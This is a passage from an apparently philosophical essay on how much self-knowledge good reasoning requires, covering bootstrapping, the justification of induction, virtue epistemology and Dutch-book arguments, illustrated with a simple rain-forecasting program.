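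Not every concept can excuse an inference in this way. Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", whose rules allow one to infer "A tonk B" from any sentence A, and then any sentence B from "A tonk B". Boghossian dismisses "tonk" as a concept nobody could really have. He finds his own invented word, "flurg", harder to dismiss. Its rules let a person call any elliptical equation flurg and infer that anything flurg corresponds to a modular form. These rules never lead from truth to falsehood, but only because of a deep result that Wiles had to prove on the way to Fermat's theorem, and coining a word doesn't entitle anyone to assume that result. Boghossian therefore counts a concept as defective if having it requires accepting a substantive theory. "Neutrino" is acceptable because someone who doubts that neutrinos exist can still understand the word.

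In the second half of the exchange, Timothy Williamson challenges Boghossian's account of what it takes to have a concept. The logician Vann McGee, for example, plainly understands "if", yet he has published an argument that modus ponens fails for certain complicated conditionals. In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch argue that facts about meaning cannot be the fundamental source of our justification for using modus ponens. Boghossian wrote in 2012 that a correct understanding of inference threatens his concept-based account.

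These objections to his explanation of blamelessness do not affect the argument that knowledge of validity cannot be a condition on every justified inference. That argument matters more here because it applies to any reasoner, however reflective.

### Inference without self-awareness

Boghossian's concertgoer at least knows which two beliefs led him to his conclusion. In his 2012 paper, Boghossian turns something like this into a general requirement that a person who reasons be aware, or able to become aware, of why he is moving from some beliefs to others. Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that ordinary inferences often fail this self-awareness condition.

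In one of her examples, you are waiting at the post office while the clerk tells the customer ahead of you what it costs to send a package. It strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to what she says, her friendly manner, face and tone of voice, and the way she handles the packages. But you could not say which features led you to the thought, or state any generalisation that connects them with kindness.

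Siegel counts this as an inference because the conclusion's justification depends on the information behind it. Your judgement is well founded if those features are good signs of kindness, but it may not be if the clerk only moves carefully out of habit. So the judgement can be reasonable or unreasonable even though you cannot say what it is based on.

Siegel considers two ways to keep the idea that you draw the conclusion because you reckon that something supports it. In the first, you reckon only that something about the clerk shows kindness. This thought is too vague to explain your conclusion, which was a response to the clerk's particular tone and gestures. In the second, you reckon that these particular features show kindness, but you cannot become aware of reckoning this. That could explain the conclusion, but Siegel finds it hard to say what the hidden reckoning adds to the fact that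 you responded to the features.

Siegel proposes that inference is a distinctive way of responding to information, and she clarifies the idea with contrasts instead of a definition. In one virtual-reality experiment, people had to pick tall yellow blocks off a moving belt and set them aside. Sometimes a block shrank after a person picked it up, and many people still put it with the tall blocks while looking straight at it. Siegel says their belief that the block was tall bypassed the evidence, whereas a person who noticed the change and wrongly discounted it would have reasoned badly.

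A defender of the self-awareness condition can call the judgement about the clerk recognition rather than inference. This would save the condition by narrowing the meaning of "inference". But how well founded your judgement is would still depend on features you cannot name, and this matters more than the label for the question of how much self-knowledge good thinking needs.

### A feeling of reliability

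Shea looks for a position between those of Boghossian, who requires a tacit belief about the inference, and Hilary Kornblith, who thinks reasoning is set apart by its flexible response to new information and doesn't require reflection on the inference. Shea agrees with Boghossian that a conclusion that seems to follow usually feels different from a thought that merely turns up, and he thinks this feeling plays a role in reasoning. He suggests that it is an epistemic feeling rather than a belief about the inference. Such a feeling is a signal that monitors and adjusts a mental process without the thinker having any concept of belief, truth or reliability. He leaves open whether a step must come with this feeling to count as an inference, which lets him stay neutral between Boghossian and Siegel.

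Psychologists have found such signals in several kinds of thinking. When people judge which way a field of scattered dots is mostly moving, their confidence is a broadly reliable guide to whether they are right, and it affects whether they will pay for more information. Infants and some nonhuman animals show similar signs of certainty and uncertainty. Researchers have also studied a "feeling of rightness" in reasoning, using puzzles such as this: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, though the answer is five. How right the first answer feels predicts how much more people think about the problem.

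Shea proposes that a similar feeling accompanies the step from premises to conclusion. Suppose that if a card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. Most people who are told that the card is green at the top easily conclude that it is red at the bottom. Now suppose that if a card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. Most people who are told that the card is not yellow at the bottom find it harder to conclude that it is not blue at the top, although this step is equally valid. On Shea's account, the second step comes with a weaker feeling of reliability, so people are more likely to stop and check it.

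Experience can change how an inference feels. Many people readily grant that for any description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it. Philosophy students learn that this assumption leads to contradictions. They may still feel inclined to make the inference, but they now feel cautious about it. A person can therefore come to reason more reliably without a description of the rule or an explicit belief about how good it is.

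This also stops the regress. The inference needs the feeling, but the feeling only has to be reliable enough, without another feeling or belief to vouch for it. Shea adapts this idea from Ernest Sosa, who holds that reflective knowledge can rest on second-order beliefs that need only be reliable.

Shea's proposal is still a hypothesis. It concerns a feeling about the reasoning step itself, but the experiments on reasoning that he cites measured how people felt about their conclusions. The feelings that researchers have measured are also rough guides, since they depend heavily on how easily an answer comes to mind. But if Shea is right, the feeling about a step does for people roughly what a log of past forecasts could do for the rain program. Shea adds that a theorist can assess how well these feelings track reliability, but thinkers often cannot. A reasoner who tries to assess this alone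 may end up using a method to test itself.

### The gas gauge

Jonathan Vogel described how such a test can go wrong in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Roxanne drives a car with a gas gauge that works well. She has never checked it and has no information about whether it is reliable, but she believes whatever it shows. One day she sets out to confirm that it works, and does the following:

1. She looks at the gauge, which reads "full", and so believes that the tank is full.
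2. She also believes, from looking at the dial, that the gauge reads "full".
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right this time.
4. She repeats this on many days, with the needle in different positions, and finds that the gauge is right every time.
5. She infers from this record that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne has never looked in the tank or used a dipstick. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping, and almost everyone agrees that she cannot learn from it that the gauge is reliable. But reliabilism seems to imply that she can. The gauge is reliable, so her beliefs about the tank count as knowledge. Her eyesight is reliable, so she knows what the dial shows. Simple deduction and induction from a long record are good ways to reason from true premises. If every step gives her knowledge, she ends up knowing that the gauge works.

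BonJour objected that reliabilism requires too little self-knowledge, while Vogel objected that it makes self-knowledge too easy to get. In Vogel's example, Roxanne correctly endorses her method, but her test would have had the same result if her gas gauge had been stuck.

Suppose she starts with credence 0.5 that the gauge works, and that a working gauge agrees with a dipstick 95 percent of the time and a broken one 25 percent of the time, independently on each trial. One agreement should raise her credence to about 0.79, and three should raise it to about 0.98. But if she compares the gauge with a belief she took from it, the two agree whether or not it works, so her credence should stay at 0.5 even after a thousand trials.

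A reliabilist might answer that checking an instrument against its own readings counts as a single process, and that this process is unreliable. But the process approves every instrument, so it is right whenever the instrument works. If nine gauges in ten work, it is right nine times in ten, which may well count as reliable.

A better answer is to add a condition, for instance that a test can give knowledge only if it could have had an unfavourable result. This is a real change to the theory, because it goes beyond counting successes. But an externalist can accept it, because it is a condition on the test and does not require Roxanne to know anything about it.

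### Epistemic circularity and easy knowledge

Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick, but nobody has a comparable way to check sense perception as a whole. William Alston discussed this problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). A man might list many of his past perceptual beliefs, note that each was true, and conclude that perception is reliable. His argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, because no premise states that perception is reliable. But he can find out that the premises are true only by relying on perception, and Alston called this epistemic circularity.

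Alston argued that an argument with this fault can still justify its conclusion. If perception is reliable, and if people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first being justified in believing that it is, then the man's premises are justified and they support his conclusion. This reasoning relies on the separation of levels that Alston used elsewhere to defend unreflective knowledge. But he recognised that it achieves little, since a crystal-ball gazer can use the ball to compile an equally impressive record for the ball. The argument shows only that if perception is reliable, we can be justified in believing that it is.

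In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen showed that the problem affects not just reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. In one of his examples, a son shopping with his father for a red table worries that the one they are looking at might be white with red light shining on it. The father replies that it looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red light. This reply should not satisfy the son, but if the father knows by looking that the table is red, he seems able to deduce that it is not white under red light.

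Cohen presents this as one side of a dilemma. If we allow sources to give knowledge before we know they are reliable, knowledge of their reliability comes too easily. If we do not, we need to know that perception is reliable before we can know anything by perceiving, and it is hard to see how we could begin. James Van Cleve later argued that we should accept the easy knowledge, because the alternative is no knowledge at all.

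For someone asking how much self-knowledge is necessary, requiring prior knowledge that a method is reliable is worse than letting that knowledge come too easily. The requirement threatens to rule out all knowledge from the senses, including a child's knowledge that there is a cup in front of her. The easy route makes it too easy to know that the senses are reliable, but it leaves the child's knowledge of the cup intact. It may also be possible to limit the damage by counting only checks that could have revealed an error. The father's reply is useless because his belief that the table is red could not have revealed a trick of the light, whereas switching off the lamp could have.

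### Induction in support of induction

Induction is the best-known method that people seem unable to check from outside. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) starts from a modern variant of David Hume's argument that we cannot justify induction. No description of past days logically implies anything about tomorrow, so a deductive argument from past experience cannot show that the future will resemble the past. An argument that induction will work because it has worked so far is itself inductive, so it uses the method it is supposed to support.

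Some reliabilists accept the second argument anyway. Van Cleve defended it in *Reliability, Justification, and the Problem of Induction* (1984), and David Papineau in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993). Its premise is that most of the inductive inferences people have drawn from true premises have had true conclusions. Its conclusion is that most such inferences, including future ones, have true conclusions. The argument is circular only in its rule, since it uses induction to reach a conclusion about induction without assuming that conclusion as a premise. On a theory such as Goldman's, a person can justifiably use a reliable rule without first believing that it is reliable, so if induction is reliable, the conclusion is justified.

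An obvious test is whether a bad method can also vouch for itself. Skillful Reasoning's *Hume's Problem of Induction* describes a counter-inductivist, who expects the future to differ from the past. When we tell him that his predictions have always been wrong, he agrees and concludes that they will start to come true. If we object that he is using counter-induction to defend itself, he asks how we defend induction.

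Two simple forecasters show how exact the parallel can be. Each evening, the inductive forecaster predicts wet or dry weather, whichever has been more common so far, and the counter-inductive forecaster predicts whichever has been less common. Neither makes a forecast if wet and dry days are equal in number. Each also records how often it has been right and applies its own method to that record to estimate the probability that its next forecast will be right. The inductive forecaster adds one to its number of right forecasts and divides by its total number of forecasts plus two. The counter-inductive forecaster adds one to its number of wrong forecasts and divides by the same figure, because it always expects the rarer result.

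Suppose each forecaster has made a thousand daily forecasts, 30 percent of those days were wet, and dry days outnumbered wet ones at every point. The inductive forecaster has always predicted dry weather and been right 700 times, while the counter-inductive forecaster has always predicted rain and been wrong 700 times. Each gives its own next forecast a 701/1,002 probability of being right, or about 70 percent.

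Two forecasters make opposite forecasts for tomorrow, so exactly one of them will be right, yet each gives itself a 70 percent chance of being right. One forecaster is right whenever the other is wrong, so their self-ratings will always be equal. Someone who saw only these ratings would have no basis for choosing between the forecasters.

Their ratings can also be low. If dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, the inductive forecaster predicts dry weather before every wet day and makes no forecast before dry days. After 500 forecasts, all wrong, it rates its chance of being right next time at 1/502. The counter-inductive forecaster has been right all 500 times and gives itself the same chance. Unlike Roxanne's test of her gauge, then, the inductive argument for induction can fail, because a long run of bad inductive predictions would count against induction by its own standard.

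If both climates continue as before, the inductive forecaster's rating of itself is accurate in each and the counter-inductive forecaster's is badly wrong in each. This difference will not persuade a counter-inductivist, who does not expect the climates to continue as before. Van Cleve and Papineau need not persuade him. They can say that counter-induction is unreliable, so its support for itself justifies nothing. If they are right that induction is reliable, they have explained how we could be justified in believing so. Even then, they have not given anyone who doubts induction a reason to start using it, and a reasoner cannot establish that its method is the good one just by noting that the method supports itself.

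*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* argues that we can, without circularity, justify induction deductively as a means to one end and deduction inductively as a means to a different end. This makes the justification depend on what the method is for, and a reasoner would not have to use a method to approve that same method.

### A limit on what a method can infer about itself

Matthias Hild's *Inductive Incompleteness* (2006) states that either an inductive method cannot admit its own fallibility, or there is some hypothesis that it cannot infer and cannot infer to be out of its reach. On this result, a method that can reason about its own performance and admit that it may be wrong cannot give a full account of its limits.

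The second possibility violates a principle called negative introspection, which says that a reasoner who does not believe something believes that they do not believe it. Most people satisfy the principle in easy cases. For example, someone who has no opinion about whether there is life on one of Jupiter's moons can usually say so. Hild's result implies that a reasoner who admits that their method is fallible must violate the principle somewhere, by lacking at least one belief without being able to recognize that they lack it.

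John Norton's *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* shows that no non-trivial calculus can capture all the facts about which propositions in a domain support which others. Hild's theorem instead concerns what a method can infer about its own reach.

An inductive reasoner does better to admit that it is fallible, since induction sometimes goes wrong. A reasoner that admits this can still conclude from its record that its method is mostly reliable, as Van Cleve and Papineau want. But Hild's result means it cannot also give a complete list of the hypotheses its method will never reach.

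## Which properties make a belief-forming process virtuous

The counter-inductive forecaster rates itself as highly as its rival rates itself, so a reasoner's approval of its own method cannot be what makes the method good. Virtue epistemologists explain what is good about a belief by the intellectual virtues that produced it, but they disagree about what those virtues are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, virtue reliabilists count stable and reliable faculties such as sight and memory as virtues, while virtue responsibilists count character traits such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage. Demski's sense of "virtuous" is different and concerns whether a reasoner is willing to believe a process's next output.

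### Reliable faculties

Ernest Sosa introduced intellectual virtues into the contemporary debate in 1980. In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* he defines a virtue by a field of claims, a set of conditions and an environment. A thinker has the virtue if her inner nature means she would most likely be right about any claim in that field when she met those conditions in that environment. For sight, the field might be the colours and shapes of objects, the conditions good light and arm's length, and the environment the surface of the earth. Her inner nature would include good eyes and a healthy nervous system. She needs to be able to tell that something is green and square, but she doesn't need to be able to tell that it is chartreuse or has a thousand sides.

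The rain program nearly fits this definition. Its field is tomorrow's rain, its condition is a complete record, its environment is any climate in which the frequency of rain settles, and its inner nature is its code. If calibration counts as being right, the program fits worst on the requirement that the subject have beliefs. Sosa's simplest virtuous subject is an infant or animal that responds to food almost as a thermometer responds to heat, but he stipulates that it is complex enough to have beliefs.

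Defining virtue relative to an environment helps answer the new evil demon problem, an objection to Goldman's theory. Suppose a demon gives someone exactly our experiences but makes her beliefs about her surroundings false. Her processes are unreliable, yet she seems as justified as we are. Sosa replies that her faculties are virtues relative to our environment but not to hers. He could say the same about the two copies of the rain program in different climates.

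A process can also be reliable without being a virtue. Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, describes Hercules, who tosses a coin to find out whether it is sunny or cloudy. To spare him embarrassment, Zeus changes the weather to match the coin. Hercules is always right, but not because of anything in his own nature, and he would start making mistakes if Zeus stopped.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

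Sosa later compared beliefs with an archer's shots. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains, a shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. A belief is apt if it is true because the believer is competent. In an example from Linda Zagzebski, Mary glances into the living room, sees a man in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is in the room. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband happens to be dozing in another chair, out of her sight. Mary formed a true belief competently, but her competence is not why it is true.

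Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. It requires no knowledge of the competence behind the belief, so an infant can have it. Reflective knowledge also requires a grasp of that competence. In Sosa's early work, this means the belief fits coherently into the thinker's view of her own beliefs and where they come from. His later definition, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Virtue Epistemology*, is that a person has reflective knowledge of something if she aptly believes that she aptly believes it.

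Sosa's early chapter suggests that this grasp makes people more reliable. An adult who knows something about nutrition and perception is presumably better at recognising food than an animal that only senses it. In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa gives a different reason, using the example of the huntress Diana, who takes a long shot in the dark while drunk. If she hits through superb skill, the shot is apt, but taking it was still too risky to be a good choice. A thinker with reflective knowledge does better than Diana by also judging well whether to risk a belief.

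Sosa does not think that a detailed account of oneself is enough. He imagines a victim whose beliefs demons choose by throwing dice. By coincidence, the beliefs fit together perfectly. Some trace each of his other beliefs to a reliable faculty and explain how he acquired it, and there are further levels of such beliefs above these. Yet he believes that a black lump of coal is in front of him while his visual experience is of a white snowball. Something is plainly wrong with how he thinks, even though he has a complete theory of his own reliability.

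Hilary Kornblith objects that reflecting on one's beliefs is meant to make one more reliable, but does not generally do so. If he is right, reflective knowledge is no better than animal knowledge. *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, which defends Sosa's distinction between the two, acknowledges that few philosophers have adopted it.

The Diana example suggests a reply, because knowing one's competence can change which beliefs one forms. Suppose a birdwatcher identifies 90 birds in 100 correctly in good light and 50 in 100 in poor light. If she sees equal numbers in each, 70 percent of her identifications are right. If she knows her limits and gives no opinion in poor light, 90 percent are right, though she misses the true beliefs she would have formed in poor light. The reply works only if she judges her limits accurately, and a habit of giving no opinion in poor light would produce the same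 record without any reflection.

### Integration into a cognitive character

John Greco builds his theory on such habits. He wants to exclude two kinds of reliable process, and Palermos retells an example of each. In one, a rare brain lesion reliably causes its victim to believe that he has a brain lesion. In the other, a student in a maths test picks the correct algorithm on a whim, when she could just as easily have picked a wrong one. Neither person's belief seems to count as knowledge, because the lesion's effect is unconnected to the rest of the man's thinking and the student's choice doesn't come from a stable disposition.

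Greco therefore requires a belief to come from the thinker's cognitive character, the stable and reliable dispositions she manifests when trying to believe the truth. A process belongs to that character only if it is integrated, meaning it interacts cooperatively with her other ways of forming beliefs.

Greco's example of a cat and a mouse shows why integration does not require reflection. A woman seems to see a cat asleep on the couch and believes it is there. She also seems to see a mouse run across the floor, but much less clearly, so she waits for more evidence. Greco says that she is sensitive to the reliability of these experiences because she is ready to trust the clear one but not the fleeting one, even if she has no beliefs about her experiences or their reliability.

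Truetemp's new implant is not integrated with the rest of his thinking, because he has not learned from his other faculties when to trust it and when to ignore it. He lacks causal connections between the implant and those faculties, and these could develop without his ever thinking about them. His ignorance of the device is not the problem, since most people know equally little about their optic nerves.

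Daniel Breyer develops a version of this account that does not require people to be aware of what justifies their beliefs. He describes Samuel, who can recognise his friends when their faces are nearly expressionless but not when they smile, because the brain mechanisms that recognise faces and emotions do not work together. Samuel is unaware of this. Integration can therefore fail without the thinker noticing, and presumably it can succeed unnoticed too.

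It is hard to say how much interaction is enough. Breyer discusses Annie, a lifelong atheist who experiences God through a previously dormant faculty. He counts the faculty as integrated if she is comfortable with her new belief and her other mechanisms do not interfere. By that standard, someone who calmly accepted the beliefs an implant gave them could have knowledge from it on the first day. But a much stricter standard might exclude ordinary perception, because on Jerry Fodor's influential view much of the mind consists of specialised systems that work largely in isolation.

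Palermos (2021), in *System Reliabilism and Basic Beliefs*, proposes a middle way between these standards. He holds that a basic belief is responsible if nothing defeats it but the thinker is capable of having defeaters for it. Perception can meet this condition even if the visual system works in isolation. For example, two lines of equal length may still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but she no longer believes that they are.

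Palermos also argues that, in realistic cases, people can learn when a process is unreliable only if they use it habitually. A new implant would therefore fail this condition, even if its owner felt calm about it. An owner who had lived with the implant for years and learned to ignore it near an oven could gain knowledge from it, so the condition excludes new devices but not all devices.

Breyer and Greco have also proposed a more demanding version, in which the thinker must have taken responsibility for the mechanism, partly by recognising herself as the source of her beliefs. *Belief Ownership without Authorship* objects with a case in which a man learns that the implant producing his temperature beliefs is reliable, and takes responsibility for it. Scientists then erase his memory of what he learned. He still meets the condition because he once took responsibility, but his temperature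 beliefs no longer seem to be his own. A condition on how his mechanisms interact now does not depend on that past act.

### A motive for truth

Responsibilists think that reliability alone leaves out what makes a thinker admirable. In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), Zagzebski defines a virtue as a deep and lasting acquired excellence that requires both a characteristic motive and reliable success in achieving its end. An open-minded person, for example, considers opposing views because she wants the truth, and usually gets closer to it as a result.

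She supports the addition with an argument about value. A good cup of coffee is no better because a reliable machine made it, and likewise a true belief is no better just because a reliable process produced it. Knowledge seems better than mere true belief, so she looks for its extra value in the thinker's virtuous agency. Greco and Sosa reply that success through ability is worth more than success by luck, as with the archer. But the coffee machine also succeeds through a stable disposition of its own, so they need to explain why ability adds value to the archer's success but not to the machine's.

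An objection from psychology is that few people may have the traits responsibilists admire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Mark Alfano's argument that trivial factors, such as mood or whether everyone else in the room agrees, strongly influence what people believe. If knowledge had to come from stable traits such as open-mindedness, most people would know very little. Nathan King replies that Zagzebski requires only the kind of motivated inquiry a virtuous person would carry out, which someone can do once without having the trait.

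This reply still requires a motive, which simple perception does not seem to need. Someone who hears a loud bang knows that there was a bang, even if she has no interest in finding anything out. A responsibilist could say that people always have a minimal concern for truth, but it is hard to see what this concern contributes when the belief would have formed without it. More plausibly, faculties are enough for simple knowledge, and motives matter for achievements such as understanding and wisdom, a division the encyclopedia also discusses.

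Whether a process without motives can be virtuous depends on the kind of virtue. It can be excellent by Sosa's three measures, which apply to any performance with an aim, including an unintended one such as a heartbeat. Even the coffee example allows this, since a reliable machine is a better machine whether or not its reliability makes the coffee better. But the process cannot have open-mindedness or courage in Zagzebski's sense, because those virtues require motives. Greco's theory is harder to apply to such a process, because it identifies a thinker's character by what she does when she wants the truth.

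A critic might credit the rain program's success to its programmer, but the program's forecasts are attributable to the rule it runs, even if only the programmer deserves praise. Wayne Riggs distinguishes these two senses of credit in reply to a similar problem that Jennifer Lackey raises about people. If someone were born knowing something, natural selection would deserve the credit, but she would still know it. Riggs answers that a true belief must be attributable to the thinker, but she does not have to deserve praise for it.

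### Six candidate properties

Together, the accounts suggest six properties that could make a process virtuous. The properties differ in how much self-knowledge they require and how precisely one can define them for an algorithm.

| Property | Self-knowledge required | Can one define it for an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | None | Yes, over a stated range |
| Stability | None | Yes |
| Integration | None, unless the thinker must take responsibility for the mechanism | Yes, after choosing the components and the amount of interaction |
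| Responsiveness to error | None for correcting a belief; records of past credences for correcting a method by its results | Yes |
| Motive for truth | None | Only its target and its effects |
| Grasp of one's own competence | Knowledge of one's own beliefs, self-identification and endorsement, with at least an outline of the method | Largely, if the algorithm has credences about itself |

A definition of reliability has to state a range, which Sosa's field, conditions and environment supply. A program with fixed code is automatically stable. A program that picked a rule at random each evening would not be stable, even on an evening when it happened to pick entry 17, and would be in the same position as the maths student. If a program rewrites its own rules, the rewriting procedure has to be stable.

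Integration does not apply to a program with a single rule. Suppose the programmer adds a second routine that forecasts rain from air pressure. The routines are integrated if the program combines their forecasts and gives more weight to whichever has done better in similar weather, but not if it simply prints both. One can define this kind of interaction exactly, but the definition will not determine how much of it a virtue needs.

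The rain program responds to error in a limited way. If it forecasts a 301/1,002 chance of rain and the day is dry, it lowers its next forecast to 301/1,003 without needing any information about itself. To correct its rule from its own results, it would need the log of its past forecasts. But an automatic adjustment could use that log without the program having any beliefs about its method, much as Greco's woman distrusts a fleeting glimpse without any such beliefs.

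A motive for truth requires none of the four kinds of self-knowledge, since a child can want to know what is in a box without thinking about her own beliefs. A programmer can give an algorithm a similar target by defining a penalty for it to minimize, such as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. A forecast of 30 percent then receives a penalty of 0.49 on a wet day and 0.09 on a dry one. A program that always switches to the rule with the lowest total penalty behaves in some ways as if it wanted to be accurate. But if the programmer reversed the penalty, the program would favor inaccurate forecasts just as consistently, and a responsibilist can fairly deny that it cares about truth in either case.

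Only a grasp of one's own competence requires several kinds of self-knowledge. The thinker must know what she believes, attribute the belief to a competence of her own, and regard that competence as reliable. She can describe the competence roughly, and "I can tell by looking" may be enough.

One can ask whether an algorithm gives accurate probabilities to claims about its own reliability. Sosa's later definition also requires the endorsement itself to be apt. If the programmer types in a high rating for entry 17, the rating may be correct, but it has the same fault as Roxanne's test of her gauge. If the program instead works out the rating by comparing its forecasts with the weather, a bad rule would get a lower rating, so there is much better reason to call the rating apt.

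## Trusting one's own future beliefs

A reasoner who knows how she forms beliefs can often predict what she will believe later, and this changes which norms apply to her. A plan to change her mind in a certain way can be faulty even if the same change would be harmless when she didn't foresee it. The standard rule for changing credences is Bayesian updating, also called conditionalization. Someone who learns A should set her new credence in B to her old credence in B given A, which is her old credence in A and B together divided by her old credence in A. The usual argument for the rule is a diachronic Dutch book, in which the bets are made at different times.

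### A Dutch book against a known plan

Suppose a sailor has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight, and credence 0.8 that there will be a storm tomorrow given that it falls. But she plans to give a storm a credence of only 0.6 if she finds in the morning that the barometer has fallen. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three transactions, each fair by her credences at the time:

1. Tonight she pays $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a storm. If the barometer doesn't fall, the bookmaker cancels the bet and refunds her money.
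2. Also tonight, she pays $0.10 for a ticket that pays $0.20 if the barometer falls.
3. In the morning, if the barometer has fallen, she sells the storm ticket back for $0.60.

If the barometer falls, she loses $0.20 on the storm ticket and gains $0.10 on the other ticket. If it doesn't fall, she gets her $0.80 back on the storm ticket and loses $0.10 on the other. She is $0.10 worse off in both cases, and the storm makes no difference because she no longer holds a ticket on it.

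Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states the argument in general form. The sure loss equals the agent's credence in the evidence multiplied by the gap between her conditional credence and her planned one, here 0.5 × 0.2. If the sailor planned to move to 0.9 instead, the bookmaker would take the other side of every bet and she would lose $0.05. She avoids a sure loss only if she plans to move to 0.8, her conditional credence. The argument assumes that she cannot be mistaken about what she has learned, and that exactly one of the things she might learn is true.

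A person can lose money by changing his mind without being irrational. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) describes an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 each, changes his mind about the market the next day and sells them at $18. He has lost $1,000, but he was only cutting his losses. If he had been certain on the first day that he would consider $18 a fair price on the second, paying $20 would have been foolish.

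### Updates that nobody can foresee

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the claim that every rational change of credence must be Bayesian, and Demski has adopted his position. They argue that the Dutch book works only if the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will update. Suppose the sailor has no settled plan, and thinks that after a fall in the barometer she is equally likely to have credence 0.6 or 1 in a storm. A bookmaker who sells her the storm ticket for $0.80 may have to buy it back for $1, so he can't guarantee a profit. He could if he knew which credence she would adopt, but anyone can lose money to a person with inside information.

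An agent who knows how she will update, and who will learn her evidence for certain, must therefore plan to update in the Bayesian way, though an update she cannot foresee need not be Bayesian. Jeffrey also dropped the assumption that evidence is learned for certain. Suppose the sailor reads the barometer in poor light and becomes only 70 percent sure that it has fallen. She can average her conditional credences in a storm, 0.8 if it fell and 0.3 if it didn't, weighting each by how likely she now thinks that condition is. Her new credence is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.65. Jeffrey regarded this rule too as only one permissible way to update.

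Richard Jeffrey called his theory radical probabilism. It still requires an agent to obey the laws of probability and avoid Dutch books, but it allows almost any single change of credence, and the agent does not have to point to an observation that explains the change. The one exception is that a claim with credence 0 cannot later gain a positive credence.

Demski argues that an agent can have a rule for changing its beliefs without being able to anticipate the rule's results. This answers the obvious objection that every mechanism for changing beliefs follows some rule, and that one can predict what a rule will do. Someone about to read a purported proof of a famous conjecture can't say how convincing she will find it, because she has not yet thought it through. Similarly, a program may contain a full description of its own method and still be unable to work out what the method will return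 before it has finished running. An agent can therefore represent its method without foreseeing its beliefs, and only an agent that foresees them is exposed to the sailor's Dutch book.

Ignorance of one's own habits may seem an odd reason to loosen the rules. If the sailor always lowers her credence to 0.6 when the barometer falls but has never noticed this, she is no longer planning to violate the Bayesian rule, but she will still lose money to any bookmaker who has noticed. Her ignorance excuses her but doesn't improve her credences. Demski accepts a related constraint, that an agent should not expect to depart from the Bayesian rule on average. The sailor who might move to 0.6 or to 1 meets this constraint, because her expected credence after a fall is 0.8, as the rule requires.

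The commenter on Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* also objected that which bookmakers have an unfair advantage depends on what the agent could have known at the time, and that determining this in general would require a complete epistemology. Jeffrey's argument thus assumes part of what it was meant to supply. Demski thinks a theory has to resolve this by specifying how much the agent can work out, as the theory of logical inductors does by admitting only efficiently computable betting strategies.

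### The virtuous epistemic process

Demski argues that a radical probabilist can permit almost any update without having to accept whatever she happens to believe tomorrow. His example is a psychedelic pill that rewrites people's beliefs at random. Her beliefs tomorrow could come from thinking hard tonight or from taking the pill, but she has reason to trust them only if they come from thinking. She trusts the next output of a virtuous epistemic process, and the pill interrupts that process.

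Demski gives a subtler example of an interruption than the pill, involving two people who are perfectly rational by the standards of radical probabilism and whose credences change from day to day. A sequence that follows one person's credences for three days and the other's from the fourth day on may not be rational, although each part came from a rational person. Suppose that on the third day one scholar has credence 0.7 that a manuscript is genuine and the other has credence 0.2. If the first scholar knew that she would wake up with the second scholar's opinions, a bookmaker could charge her $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if the manuscript is genuine, then buy it back the next morning for $0.20.

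The first scholar could still choose to trust the second. She might think he knows more about manuscripts, so she would adopt his credence if she learned it was 0.2. But the rules of probability don't require her to, and two rational people may never trust each other on a question that evidence can't settle.

When a reader asked how this idea of virtue followed from the axioms, Demski conceded that it didn't. He offers it as the sensible way to interpret them. The mathematics describes an agent who trusts a certain sequence of credences. The claim that these credences come from good thinking, and not from pills, is a philosophical addition.

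### Conservation of expected evidence

An agent who trusts her own thinking can't expect it to move her credence in a particular direction. According to the principle of conservation of expected evidence, her present credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how probable she now thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

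Suppose the scholar's credence that the manuscript is genuine is 0.7, but she thinks that after a week's study it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, an average of 0.6. A bookmaker can then proceed as follows:

1. He sells her, for $0.70, a ticket that pays $1 if the manuscript is genuine.
2. He buys from her, for $0.60, a certificate that pays him a sum in dollars equal to her credence in a week's time.
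3. A week later he collects on the certificate and spends exactly that sum on buying back the ticket.

If her credence is then 0.4, she pays him $0.40 and gets $0.40 back. If it is 0.8, both payments are $0.80. These payments always cancel, so she loses $0.10, the difference between the $0.70 she has paid and the $0.60 she has received. If her expected credence were higher than her present one, he would reverse the transactions.

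This bookmaker needs only her present credence and her present expectation, both of which she has herself. He doesn't need to know how she will update, so the argument also applies to unforeseeable updates. That makes the principle especially important for radical probabilists, who have given up most other restrictions on a single change of mind.

The proof assumes that the agent has credences about her own future credences. The rain program has none, so nobody could buy the certificate from it, yet it satisfies the principle. After three wet days in ten, it gives rain a probability of 4/12, or 1/3, which we can also use for the day after tomorrow. Tomorrow evening the program will print 5/13 if the day was wet and 4/13 if it was dry. Weighting these by its current probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 gives 13/39, which is also 1/3. A process can therefore satisfy the principle without any beliefs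 about itself, though it can't use the principle to check its own reasoning.

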